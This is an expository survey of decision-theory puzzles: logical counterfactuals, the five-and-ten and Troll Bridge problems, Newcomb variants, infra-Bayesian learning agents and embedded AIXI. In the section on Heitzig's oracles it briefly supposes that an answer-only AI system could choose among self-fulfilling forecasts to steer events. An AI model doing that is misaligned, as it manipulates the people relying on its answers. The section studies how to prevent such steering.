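The logical difficulty arises even where FDT's advice is appealing. A fixed function's output is a matter of logic, so an agent whose function outputs "one box" has to suppose something mathematically false to evaluate taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its function. They say that explaining how an agent could discover this graph is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

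Defenders of logical counterfactuals consider the difficulty of defining them technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. But those mathematicians don't yet know which one is impossible, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong when it can prove which act it won't take.

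Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that the function had output "both" would imply that the opaque box was empty and also that it contained a million dollars. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the view that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are true. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if A could not hold without B, then if A held, B would too. If A is impossible, it cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without B, whatever B is. "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be the same" are then both true. He attributes our reluctance to accept this to a fallible rule of thumb for judging conditionals.

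Other logicians disagree, including Huang and Wen (2026), who construct a logic in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* in which "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children would have been cured" can be false. They add worlds where the laws of logic may fail, and a function that selects the worlds relevant to each supposition. Some counterpossibles can then be false, but an agent using the logic would still need to know which impossible worlds to select.

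### Being unsure what one will do

Jessica Taylor argues against logical counterfactuals, but first uses a story to explain their appeal. You learn that you are a robot running program A. You choose act X, although you felt that you could have chosen Y. Later you run A on the same observations, and it outputs X. If you still think you could have chosen Y, you seem to need a possible world in which A outputs Y, and there is no such world. Taylor doubts that anyone could fully describe these worlds, because reasoning about them for long enough leads to a contradiction. But she accepts that a critic must also explain the robot's choice without them.

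Her first explanation is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if you had chosen Y. There are only the acts you take and the observations you make. Before choosing, you don't know which act you will take, so you can ask what follows if you take X and what follows if you take Y, then pick the act with the best guaranteed result. This requires only that you haven't yet worked out what A outputs.

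This seems close to ordinary deliberation. Someone reading a menu can wonder whether to have the fish without supposing anything impossible, even if the laws of physics already determine what she will order. But this approach works only while the agent is uncertain what it will do. An agent that becomes sure of its act too early can again be misled by a spurious proof. Taylor thinks a nonrealist would probably need the chicken rule to prevent this, and accepts that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

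Nonrealism also makes it hard to criticise anyone else's choice. Suppose an observer with a faster computer already knows that an agent will take the $5. For this observer, every statement that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true by default, so such statements can't show that the agent is making a mistake. Taylor regards this relativism as the view's main problem. She adds that in the view's most natural version, the agent updates on what it has seen. Such an agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

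Demski thinks nonrealists should use conditional probabilities instead of the "if" of logic. An agent usually calculates the probability of a result given an act by dividing the probability that both occur by the probability of the act. He suggests treating conditional probability as basic, so that a proof about the act would not automatically determine the conditional probability. He claims an agent using such probabilities could avoid both the spurious proof and the failure at the bridge.

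### If I had acted differently, my program would have been different

Taylor came to prefer a second explanation, which she calls policy-dependent source code. A program cannot produce two different policies, so if the robot had chosen Y, it would have been running some other program, say B, and would have found B when it looked at its code. When the robot asks what would have happened if program A had output Y, it wrongly assumes that it would still have seen A.

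This view blocks the spurious proof without a chicken rule.

1. Suppose the agent, which runs program A, finds a proof that A takes the $5.
2. To evaluate taking the $10, it considers worlds in which it takes the $10. In those worlds, it is running a different program.
3. The proof about A does not rule these worlds out, so "I get nothing" is no longer true in them by default.
4. The agent still receives whatever it takes. Taking the $10 therefore yields $10, and the agent prefers it.

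The argument from Löb's theorem needed the proof to make the agent take the $5, and here it does not.

The drawback is that the agent has to give up the assumption that what it observes now depends only on what it did earlier. Which program it finds depends on its whole policy, including what it does after looking. Supposing that the program had been B also means supposing a different past, in which its programmers wrote B. Taylor says this difference must eventually come from somewhere, such as a random event or the initial state of the universe. One commenter proposed a smaller change, in which the program is like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her view.

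Demski's main objection concerns an agent that chooses between left and right many times. Left always yields 10 and right yields 5, and the agent has had plenty of time to learn this. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. A world with such a program may be very different from the real one, and going right there might yield 100.

Demski imagines a series of exceptional programs. The *N*th program goes right if it has made at least *N* choices and has gone right at most 1/*N* of the time. Suppose that about one in ten of the worlds with such programs has far higher rewards than the real world. Then by about *N* = 10, one of the programs will live in such a world and go right whenever it has done so at most a tenth of the time. The real agent finds that world attractive, and it can keep believing that it might be there only if it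 does what that program does. So it would go right whenever its share of right turns fell to a tenth, and would average 9.5 per choice instead of 10. Demski admits that the argument is loose and the outcome far from certain.

Taylor replies that logical counterfactuals require an even stranger supposition. Suppose an agent's program always picks the act that best serves some goal, and left obviously serves that goal best. If the agent went right, one would have to conclude one of three things:

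- Going right serves the goal best after all.
- The agent has some other goal.
- The agent does not consistently pursue any goal.

Anyone who holds the program fixed must accept the first, which Taylor finds hardest to imagine. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to find that its program wasn't simply pursuing the original goal.

This is a reasonable account of what somebody should infer after seeing an agent go right. But Demski objects that the rewards in such an unusual agent's world seem irrelevant to the choice the real agent faces, and Taylor's reply doesn't make them relevant. She acknowledges a resemblance to the smoking case, where EDT treats an act as evidence about what sort of person one is. Demski found her view more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail on his example. Taylor doesn't claim her theory is finished, but she thinks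 it is more likely to succeed than a theory of logical counterfactuals because it doesn't require supposing anything incoherent.

### What "my algorithm" refers to

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT may not need counterpossibles. In his view, phrases like "my decision algorithm" are ambiguous. If the winning lottery number was 7, someone who says that the winning number could have been even means that a different number could have won, not that 7 could have been even. Similarly, "if my algorithm had recommended both boxes" can mean "if I had used an algorithm that recommended both boxes". This supposition is possible, because an agent could have used a different algorithm.

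A term is rigid if it picks out the same thing in every possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares use "my decision algorithm" rigidly, for the function the agent actually uses. Kocurek thinks the non-rigid reading is enough to give the advice FDT's supporters want, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It also suits people better, because they rarely know what algorithm they use. Schwarz had similarly asked why an agent shouldn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act.

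Yudkowsky and Soares had considered and rejected a version of this proposal. Suppose an agent imagines using another function *f* instead of its own function *d*. The predictor in Newcomb's problem predicted what *d* would do, so to keep the prediction in line with the act, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like *f*. This brings back the impossible supposition.

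Whether this reply works seems to depend on how the predictor gets its information. Suppose the predictor examined the agent beforehand. If the agent had run a different algorithm, the predictor would have examined that algorithm and made a different prediction, all of which is possible. The reply is stronger for two distant copies that run the same program but have never been in contact. If one had run a different program, there is no obvious reason to think the other would have too. Under FDT, each copy should cooperate because their outputs cannot differ, and that reason may not hold on the non-rigid reading.

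Kocurek himself limits his argument with a condition that he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the algorithm the agent actually uses, and let D be whatever algorithm it uses in a given world. Writing P(*x* ‖ *y*) for the probability of *x* on the counterfactual supposition that *y*, the condition is

P(D = δ ‖ D recommends *a*) = P(D = δ ‖ δ recommends *a*) = 1.

Under this condition, the agent is certain that it would still be using its actual algorithm if whichever algorithm it used had recommended *a*, and also if its actual algorithm had recommended *a*. Given this and some modest assumptions, the two readings give the same results, so the agent is supposing something impossible after all.

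People seldom meet the condition, though Kocurek mentions someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or from brain scans, and a decision theorist so committed to one theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents are a more important exception, because they may be able to read their own source code and researchers originally developed FDT with them in mind. Kocurek concludes that the condition may be reasonable for these agents, in which case FDT would have to deal with counterpossibles directly.

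However, an agent can know its own code without satisfying the condition, which also requires certainty about which algorithm it would have had. A woman who knows her blood type can still consider what would have happened if it had been different. Similarly, a robot that knows it runs A can agree with Taylor that it would have been running something else if it had acted otherwise. So Kocurek's exception is a problem for Taylor only if there is some reason to hold the program fixed, such as a distant copy whose program would not have changed.

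Kocurek also argues that agents can handle counterpossibles when they do need them. Schwarz had worried that probabilities would stop obeying the usual rules, since under an impossible supposition a statement and its negation might both be certain. Kocurek answers that an agent who supposes that a contradiction is true may be using "not" in an unusual sense, while the theorist's rules still apply to "not" in the ordinary sense. An agent could then evaluate a counterpossible by looking for a way to reinterpret the words that makes the supposition true.

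Kocurek admits that a great many reinterpretations are possible and that context determines which are reasonable, so in a sense the problem remains. He suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which ways of evaluating such suppositions lead to good results.

### Counterfactuals as personal judgements

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) keeps counterfactuals but gives up looking for the objectively correct ones. Demski proposes to treat them like probabilities, as subjective judgements that need only satisfy some rules of coherence. Probability theory allows someone to think rain is likely or unlikely, as long as her probabilities fit together, for instance with rain and no rain adding up to 1. The first rule for counterfactuals is that if an agent believes an act would have a certain result and takes the act, the result must follow.

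Without further rules, an agent can take either one box or two in Newcomb's problem. It might also prove that crossing the troll's bridge leads to an explosion and still judge that it would gain 10 by crossing, which would block the argument of *Troll Bridge*. Demski thinks this is too much freedom, because a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones.

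His Dutch book works as follows in a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a perfect predictor. Suppose that just before choosing, an agent thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of taking only the opaque box. Conditional on doing so, it expects $10. But if it reasons causally, it thinks that taking only the opaque box would bring 0.1 × $10, or $1.

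1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a contract. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its winnings minus $1. Otherwise it pays nothing.
2. The agent values the contract at 0.1 × ($10 − $1), or 90 cents, and buys it for 80 cents.
3. When choosing, the agent switches to its causal expectations. Taking one box would bring it $1 on average, so the contract would pay nothing on average. Taking both would cancel the contract.
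4. The contract now seems worthless, so the agent sells it back for 40 cents. It has lost 40 cents whichever act it takes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In one scenario, a causal decision theorist loses money on average by making a single choice, and in another, a series of choices guarantees a loss.

Demski's argument does not work if the agent is already certain that it will take both boxes, because the contract is then worthless from the start. One commenter thought this made the argument much weaker, since an agent that chooses by a fixed rule might already be certain of its choice. If the 10 per cent came only from a rule that made the agent experiment occasionally, the agent could keep the contract whenever the experiment made it take one box, so it would not be sure to lose. Demski accepted that the argument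 applies only to acts the agent still considers possible just before deciding. But he thinks reasoners with limited computing power often can't predict their own choices, so this kind of uncertainty is not unusual.

Demski concludes that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree. The easiest way to ensure this would be to calculate one from the other, as EDT does, but an agent that did so would refuse to cross the bridge. His solution requires the two to agree in reality but lets them differ inside a hypothetical proof.

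Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both +10. The argument that stops other agents begins by supposing a proof that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition, this agent's conditional expectation falls, but its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to. The agent still crosses because it expects to gain, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets +10. The argument therefore can't establish that crossing leads to −10 if such a proof exists. Löb's theorem requires that step, so the argument doesn't prove that crossing is bad. Both expectations stay at +10, and a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

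A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't reason like EDT. EDT doesn't cross either, so no agent could do well, and the problem would no longer test anything.

The solution depends on the two expectations agreeing in practice, and Demski admits that he has not constructed an agent for which they do. His example assumes they happen to be equal. One reader objected that an agent can't just have a fixed belief that crossing is worth +10, and that it needs a way to correct its counterfactuals when they don't match its conditional expectations.

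Learning does not automatically supply one. Suppose an agent plays the small Newcomb game repeatedly and considers two hypotheses. The physical hypothesis is that its choice has no effect on what is in the opaque box, and the logical hypothesis is that the contents vary with the choice. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to make either choice, the hypotheses imply the following.

| | One box | Both boxes |
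|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |

The agent takes one box and finds $10. The logical hypothesis implies this result, but so does the physical hypothesis once the agent knows that it took one box. The physical hypothesis also implies that taking both boxes would have brought $11. No observation in this round can refute that claim about taking both, so the agent may never give up the physical hypothesis.

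Demski would like to cancel and refund any bet about an act the agent didn't take, so that the logical hypothesis gains from being right about the acts the agent does take. If such bets are built in the standard way, their prices follow any proof about the result of an act, which would bring back the failure at the bridge. He therefore wants bets whose prices don't have to follow every such proof, but he leaves open how to construct them. The proposal also doesn't cover problems like counterfactual mugging, which he thinks require an updateless theory.

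In the later discussion, one reader asked whether anyone had attempted the mathematics. Another outlined a theory that was meant to avoid the Dutch book and cross the bridge, but had not fully formalised it. This reader said that the theory's choice in Newcomb's problem depended on how the problem was set up.

### Rejecting a question about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026) rejects a more ordinary kind of counterfactual in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, which considers an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. People act on the oracle's answers, so an answer can change the probability of the event it is about. One suggested remedy is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. An answer could go unread, but Heitzig objects that the person asking is going to read it, so the oracle would be describing the wrong world.

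He prefers to ask for an answer that remains correct after people have read it. If the oracle announces a probability *p* for an event B, then *p* should satisfy

P(B | the answer is *p*) = *p*.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. The answer can encourage or discourage her and her investors, depending on how confident it is. If the oracle announces 0.1, that will be correct, but so would 0.8 or 0.9 if it announced one of those instead. Requiring the answer to be correct once announced therefore doesn't determine which answer to give, and Heitzig worries that an oracle free to choose could steer events.

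An agent that relies on beliefs about its own act faces a similar difficulty. In the five-and-ten problem, believing "I will take the $5" can make it true, and so can believing "I will take the $10". Both beliefs are self-consistent, so the agent can't settle on the $10 by checking consistency alone. It has to compare the two acts, including the one it won't take.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. The oracle reports the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on some part of it. Every set that meets this condition includes 0.4, the probability of success in the example if the oracle gives no information. Announcing 0.4 would lower the probability to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to about 0.23, and so on towards 0.1. The smallest set therefore contains 0.1 but neither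 0.8 nor 0.9.

One could instead require the set to include every individual answer that would become correct if the oracle gave it. The smallest such set runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Either rule takes the choice away from the oracle, but its designers still have to choose between the two rules, and Heitzig leaves open which is better.

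## The view that agents who learn avoid these problems

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, criticizes decision theorists for starting with an agent that already has a finished model of its situation and then asking how it should choose. For EDT the model is a probability distribution, for CDT it is a diagram of physical causes, and for FDT it is a diagram that also shows what depends logically on the agent's decision. In the discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), Kosoy objected that a type of model means little without a method for learning models of that type. She prefers to ask what an agent could learn to do well over many trials. She doubts it is worth solving problems that arise only because a theorist has built logic into the agent by hand.

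### Newcomb's problem every day

If an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day and keeps an average of what each choice has earned, these averages approach the values that EDT gives the two choices, so the agent settles on taking one box. According to Kosoy, almost any reasonable form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) leads to the same choice.

This is surprising because such an agent seems to reason causally, by trying things and learning what they bring about. But it infers causes from correlations, and it can't tell a correct prediction from an effect of its choice, so it comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. One could call it an EDT agent instead, but Kosoy then asks what a CDT agent that learns would be like. Researchers can identify physical causes by intervening from outside on what they study. The agent's choices are not interventions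 in this sense, because the being foresees them.

The being also has to foresee the agent's random experiments. If it predicts only what the agent usually does, an agent that usually takes one box finds $1,001,000 whenever it experiments with taking both, and an agent that usually takes both finds nothing when it experiments with taking one. Either agent's experience favours taking both. Kosoy accepts that a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities rather than its actual choice is harder to learn about.

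### What learning requires

In Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. The usual measure of success is regret, which is how much more reward the agent would have received had it known the truth from the start. A good learner's average regret per trial shrinks towards zero whichever of its hypotheses is true.

No agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose that in one possible world act A leads permanently to a good state and act B permanently to a bad one, and in another world the results are reversed. The agent can't learn which world it is in before its first act, and that act decides the outcome. Guarantees about learning therefore usually assume that there are no traps, meaning acts with irreversible bad consequences. Even without traps, learning may take too long. If a machine pays out only for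 the right password of 20 binary digits, there are more than a million candidates, and each wrong guess rules out only one.

Predictors raise a further difficulty. Bayesian learning works well when one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, but the agent can't have such a hypothesis if the world contains a predictor that can simulate it. That predictor is too complicated for the agent to simulate, since the agent would have to simulate itself being simulated, and so on. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can describe only some features of their world.

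### Preparing for the worst

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of a probability that lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. A hypothesis can also specify one regularity and leave everything else open. For example, it might require every second digit in a sequence to be 0 but put no constraint on the others, which may follow a pattern too complicated for any computer.

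The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set. If *M* is the set, it picks the policy π that maximises

min E_μ[U | π],

where the minimum runs over the distributions μ in *M*. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.45, and the agent can have $4 for certain or a ticket that pays $12 on heads.

| | Heads 0.3 | Heads 0.45 | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
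| Ticket | $3.60 | $5.40 | $3.60 | $4.50 |
| Certain payment | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |

The infra-Bayesian agent takes the $4, while a Bayesian who thought the two distributions equally likely would take the ticket. Including all the probabilities between 0.3 and 0.45 would not change the infra-Bayesian agent's choice, because the worst case is always at one end of the range.

An agent with several such hypotheses gives each one an ordinary prior probability, works out the worst case within each, and averages the results. It is therefore pessimistic only about what a hypothesis does not specify.

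### How to describe a predictor

A standard hypothesis in reinforcement learning specifies what the agent will observe after each act, but it cannot directly express that somebody has already predicted the act. Kosoy and Appel instead let the hypothesis include every prediction the predictor might make, and add that the agent receives an infinite reward if the prediction is false. In Newcomb's problem, the possibilities are as follows.

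| | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite reward | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Infinite reward | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Because a false prediction would bring infinite reward, it can never be the worst case. The agent therefore plans as if the being will predict correctly, and takes one box. Without the infinite reward, the worst case would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both.

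The agent never receives this reward, and no observation can refute the hypothesis, because the being's predictions are always right. Kosoy introduced the device as an ad hoc trick. She and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions, which represents an event the hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the reward is infinite.

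In counterfactual mugging, an agent that simply updated on heads would refuse to pay the $100. Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps two extra numbers, the prior probability of what the agent has observed and the expected utility from the cases that did not occur. After heads, the prior probability is ½. The expected utility from tails is ½ × $10,000, or $5,000, if the predictor expected the agent to pay, and zero if it did not. Paying would falsify a prediction of refusal, so the worst case for an agent that pays is ½ × (−$100) + $5,000, or $4,950. Refusing would falsify a prediction of payment, so the worst case for an agent that refuses is zero. The updated agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

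EDT goes wrong in XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. Paying is then evidence that there are no termites, so EDT may recommend it, even though paying has no effect on the termites. Suppose termites are present 1 per cent of the time and cost $1,000,000. Under one hypothesis, they occur 1 per cent of the time whatever the agent does, so refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000. Another hypothesis, that paying keeps termites away, also fits everything the agent observes. But it doesn't specify whether a letter will come, so in the worst case no letter comes and the agent loses $1,000,000. Kosoy argues that the agent will act on the hypothesis with the better guarantee and refuse to pay.

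She considers an agent that repeatedly faces a finite problem with a predictor that can foresee what the agent would do in each situation. Her general claim is that the agent will eventually earn as much as the best policy in UDT's sense if there are no traps, the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis, and the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

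The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes can break this condition. Suppose the being fills the large box only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If it predicts that you would take both, it leaves the box empty, so you never see the million and the prediction is never tested. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore gains nothing by planning to take only the large box, because the worst case is an empty box whatever it plans. A small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction would solve the problem, since the prediction would sometimes be tested. The agent could also randomise its own acts slightly, but Kosoy finds this "a little hacky". She suggests that the condition may be a reasonable standard of fairness for decision problems, though she isn't sure. FDT's supporters would reject that standard, since they think there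 is a right answer in the transparent case too.

### A link to agents that search for proofs

Kosoy also found that infra-Bayesian choice can take the same form as proof-based choice. Let *B* be the agent's beliefs, which leave the prediction completely open. The agent picks the act *a* with the largest *u* for which

*B* and "the predictor expects *a*" together imply "if the prediction is accurate, the expected reward is at least *u*".

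Here "and" means the distributions that two sets have in common, and "imply" means that one set lies inside another. Proof-based agents follow the same rule, but with provability instead of implication between beliefs. Kosoy checked the equivalence for sets of ordinary probability distributions and expects it to hold more widely.

In the five-and-ten problem, expecting to take the $5 implies a reward of $5, and expecting to take the $10 implies a reward of $10. Neither statement is vacuously true, because *B* rules out neither prediction. If *B* did rule one out, its intersection with that prediction would be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the excluded act would seem to guarantee the highest possible reward, and the agent would take it. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, but it follows from how the theory represents impossibility rather than from a separate instruction.

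### Populations of copied robots

Kosoy treats anthropics as a problem about learning too. She imagines robots that each remember their own history, in an environment that can copy them. If the environment makes ten copies of every robot that sees a certain light, most robots will remember seeing the light more often than it physically appears.

In her simplest example, each robot is in state 0 or state 1, and there is one robot at the start, in state 0. At each step, a robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. After one step, the only robot remembers 01. After two steps, one robot remembers 010 and another remembers 011. After three steps, three robots remember 0101, 0110 and 0111. The table shows how the robots' memories of their first three states change.

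| Step | Robots | Remember 010 first | Remember 011 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

A single probability distribution over histories has to give 010 one probability, but the correct probability for a randomly chosen robot is 1/2 at step two and 1/3 at step three. In this example the shares converge to about 0.38 and 0.62, so an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis eventually works. Kosoy shows that this can fail once the robots can choose what to do.

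Suppose one act puts a robot in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, a second act duplicates robots in state 0, and a third duplicates robots in state 1. If the robots alternate the first act with the second, 2/3 of them will remember any given random move as leading to state 0, but only 1/3 will if they alternate it with the third. The outcome a robot should expect from the random move therefore depends on what it will do afterwards, much as the contents of Newcomb's box seem to depend on a later choice.

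Kosoy therefore uses the same device. In her hypothesis, an adversary picks a moment and guesses the robots' policy up to then. It simulates the population under that policy, picks one robot's history at random, and shows the agent the observations in that history. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, it receives the unbeatable reward, here the highest ordinary reward rather than an infinite one. It also receives this reward after the chosen moment. Because the hypothesis doesn't fix the moment, it covers the split at step two and every later split. Kosoy expects the average robot to learn this hypothesis and do nearly as well as possible, but she has not verified that it would reach the best achievable average.

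The same reasoning should work for any fixed way of weighting the robots. Kosoy concludes that ways of counting minds are like frames of reference, and that an agent can be rational in all of them at once. Suppose each robot repeatedly tosses its own fair coin, and the environment duplicates it after each tails. If every robot counts equally, nearly all of them will eventually remember tails about two times in three. If each copy gets half the weight of the robot it came from, robots that remember tails about half the time will eventually have nearly all the weight. Each robot can learn from its own memories without deciding how to count.

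This explains both the halfer's and the thirder's numbers in the same way, but it relies on agents having long memories. A robot about to see its first toss has nothing to learn from, and an agent making a single decision would still have to choose which average matters, as in anthropic decision theory. Kosoy's simple model also leaves out memory loss, which she says would need a more complicated model. Beauty has no record of earlier experiments, and the drug removes the little she might have learned in this one.

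### Does the repeated case answer the single one?

People who developed UDT and FDT wanted a reason to take one box even if the offer came only once. Kosoy replies that an agent must have learned that the predictor is reliable, for example by meeting many predictors, and that it would also have learned in the process that taking one box earns more. She adds that taking both boxes would feel less sensible if the experiment happened every day and the people who took one box kept ending up richer.

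A two-boxer can answer that repeating a mistake does not make it correct. What agents learn also depends on how they repeat the problem. Neal's predictor bases its prediction on a person's hidden group. If one person plays many times, she will average $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, and will learn to take both. If many different people play once each and pool their results, they will find that one-boxers do far better. Both are repetitions of the same case, and choosing between them requires deciding whether the participant should treat her group as fixed, which is what evidential and causal theorists were arguing about.

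Abram Demski agrees with Kosoy that one cannot separate learning from deciding, but he wants to keep some one-shot problems. His example is a predictor that is much weaker than the agent and learns from the agent's past choices. A patient agent will take one box so that the predictor keeps expecting it to, but a very impatient one may not. If the predictor simply assumes the agent will repeat its previous choice, taking both boxes gains $1,000 today and costs $1,000,000 next time. An agent that values a dollar next time at less than a tenth of a cent today will take both. Kosoy thinks it should, because that is what its preferences recommend. Demski replies that if the predictor could study the agent's program before the first round, an agent that predictably took one box would be richer immediately, so impatience would not justify taking both. A similar problem arises if the agent knows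 this is the last such choice it will face.

Kosoy doubts that a weak predictor could be reliable from the start, since a stronger agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answers that the agent could do this but has no reason to. He suggests that an agent can practise by reasoning about smaller problems of the same kind before it acts, just as someone who has just learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games without playing them all. In this sense even a single choice belongs to a series, although the agent only thinks through the other choices.

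Kosoy now considers this idea powerful. She has proposed an agent with access to a computer, which it treats as part of its environment and uses to learn how programs behave. Such an agent could discover that if it avoids calculations too demanding for the weak predictor to follow, and then cooperates, the predictor cooperates too. The two positions are therefore closer than they seem, but Kosoy sees no need for the agent to prove theorems from fixed axioms, since it could learn from experience which axioms are useful.

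Kosoy and Demski still disagree about problems that depend on logic. Kosoy once joked about a "predictor" whose whole program is an instruction to defect, plus a note saying that it defects only because it knows you will. The program predicts nothing, so an agent has no reason to care about the note, and she suspects that some logical puzzles are just as unfair. Demski thinks an infra-Bayesian agent might well discard whatever hypotheses lead it astray at Troll Bridge, but he objects that its success would not explain how to reason correctly about the bridge. A capable learner would probably end up using logic internally, and one could then ask how that reasoning avoids the spurious argument. The original question therefore remains for somebody who wants to understand counterfactual reasoning, though it may not matter to somebody who wants an agent that performs well.

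### Agents that predict themselves

Two papers from 2025 examine agents that learn about their own acts as well as their surroundings. Both start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses acts by their expected reward. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it predicts. An agent that also predicts itself may become certain that it won't take some act. The probability of any result given that act is then 0/0, which is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem.

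In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses one very broad mixture of hypotheses to predict both acts and observations. The mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never has to divide by zero, but its predictions may still be bad. In an environment where each observation repeats the agent's last act, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of acts, the probability the agent assigns to the whole run of correct observations tends to zero, which does not happen with AIXI's own mixture.

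The troublesome sequences follow no computable pattern, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. The failure also depends on the fact that the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop producing output. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent eventually predicts any computable deterministic environment correctly, whatever it does. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance.

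Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, instead explicitly require every act to have positive probability after every history, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. An agent can meet it by giving a little weight to the hypothesis that everything, including its own behaviour, is random.

Such agents can learn to cooperate with copies of themselves. Suppose two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other nothing. Neither knows at first that the other is a copy, but each gives this a prior probability α. Let *m* be the probability that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the agents start to cooperate once

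α > *m* / (1 + *m*),

which is the point at which each thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. If α is 0.1, for example, this happens when *m* falls below 1/9. With a much smaller α they may defect forever, because even an unrelated player has some probability of always defecting.

Once the agents are certain to cooperate, the probability of defecting is zero, and they need another way to judge what would happen if they defected. Meulemans and colleagues treat certainty as the limit of a series of less certain cases. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. Given that it defects, the other is certain to defect, however small ε is, and this stays true in the limit. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 2. If the agent instead gives probability ε to defecting while the other cooperates, defecting is worth 3 in the limit, and it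 should defect. Both series end with certainty that both will cooperate, so that certainty doesn't determine what would happen if the agent defected.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any set of fixed, non-random policies can be stable when agents have to learn what rewards their acts bring as well. Whatever those policies are, the agents can hold beliefs that make each agent's policy the best available to it and that nothing it observes will contradict. For instance, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never test that belief.

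The theorem covers an agent that takes the $5 every day because it believes the $10 would bring it nothing. This agent needs no spurious proof, and its experience will agree with its belief however many times it repeats the problem. Learning helps only if something makes the agent take the $10 at least once, which would show it that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues therefore stress the need for robust exploration.

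## When a dissolution changes the subject

Many proposals for dealing with these puzzles replace a disputed question with an exact one. Armstrong works out what Beauty should pay for a coupon, whereas halfers and thirders wanted to know how confident she should be. Kosoy asks what an agent could learn to do well over many trials, whereas Newcomb's problem is about a single choice. An exact question can have a definite answer without being the question people were arguing about. Mid-twentieth-century philosophers disagreed about when such a replacement is legitimate, and a puzzle about circles from the 1880s shows how hard it can be to tell.

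### Carnap's method

Rudolf Carnap, a central figure in the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted philosophy to be as rigorous as the exact sciences, gave the method its best-known form in 1950. He called it explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. As Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (2015), he set four requirements for the new concept:

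- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: it has explicit rules of use.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other requirements allow.

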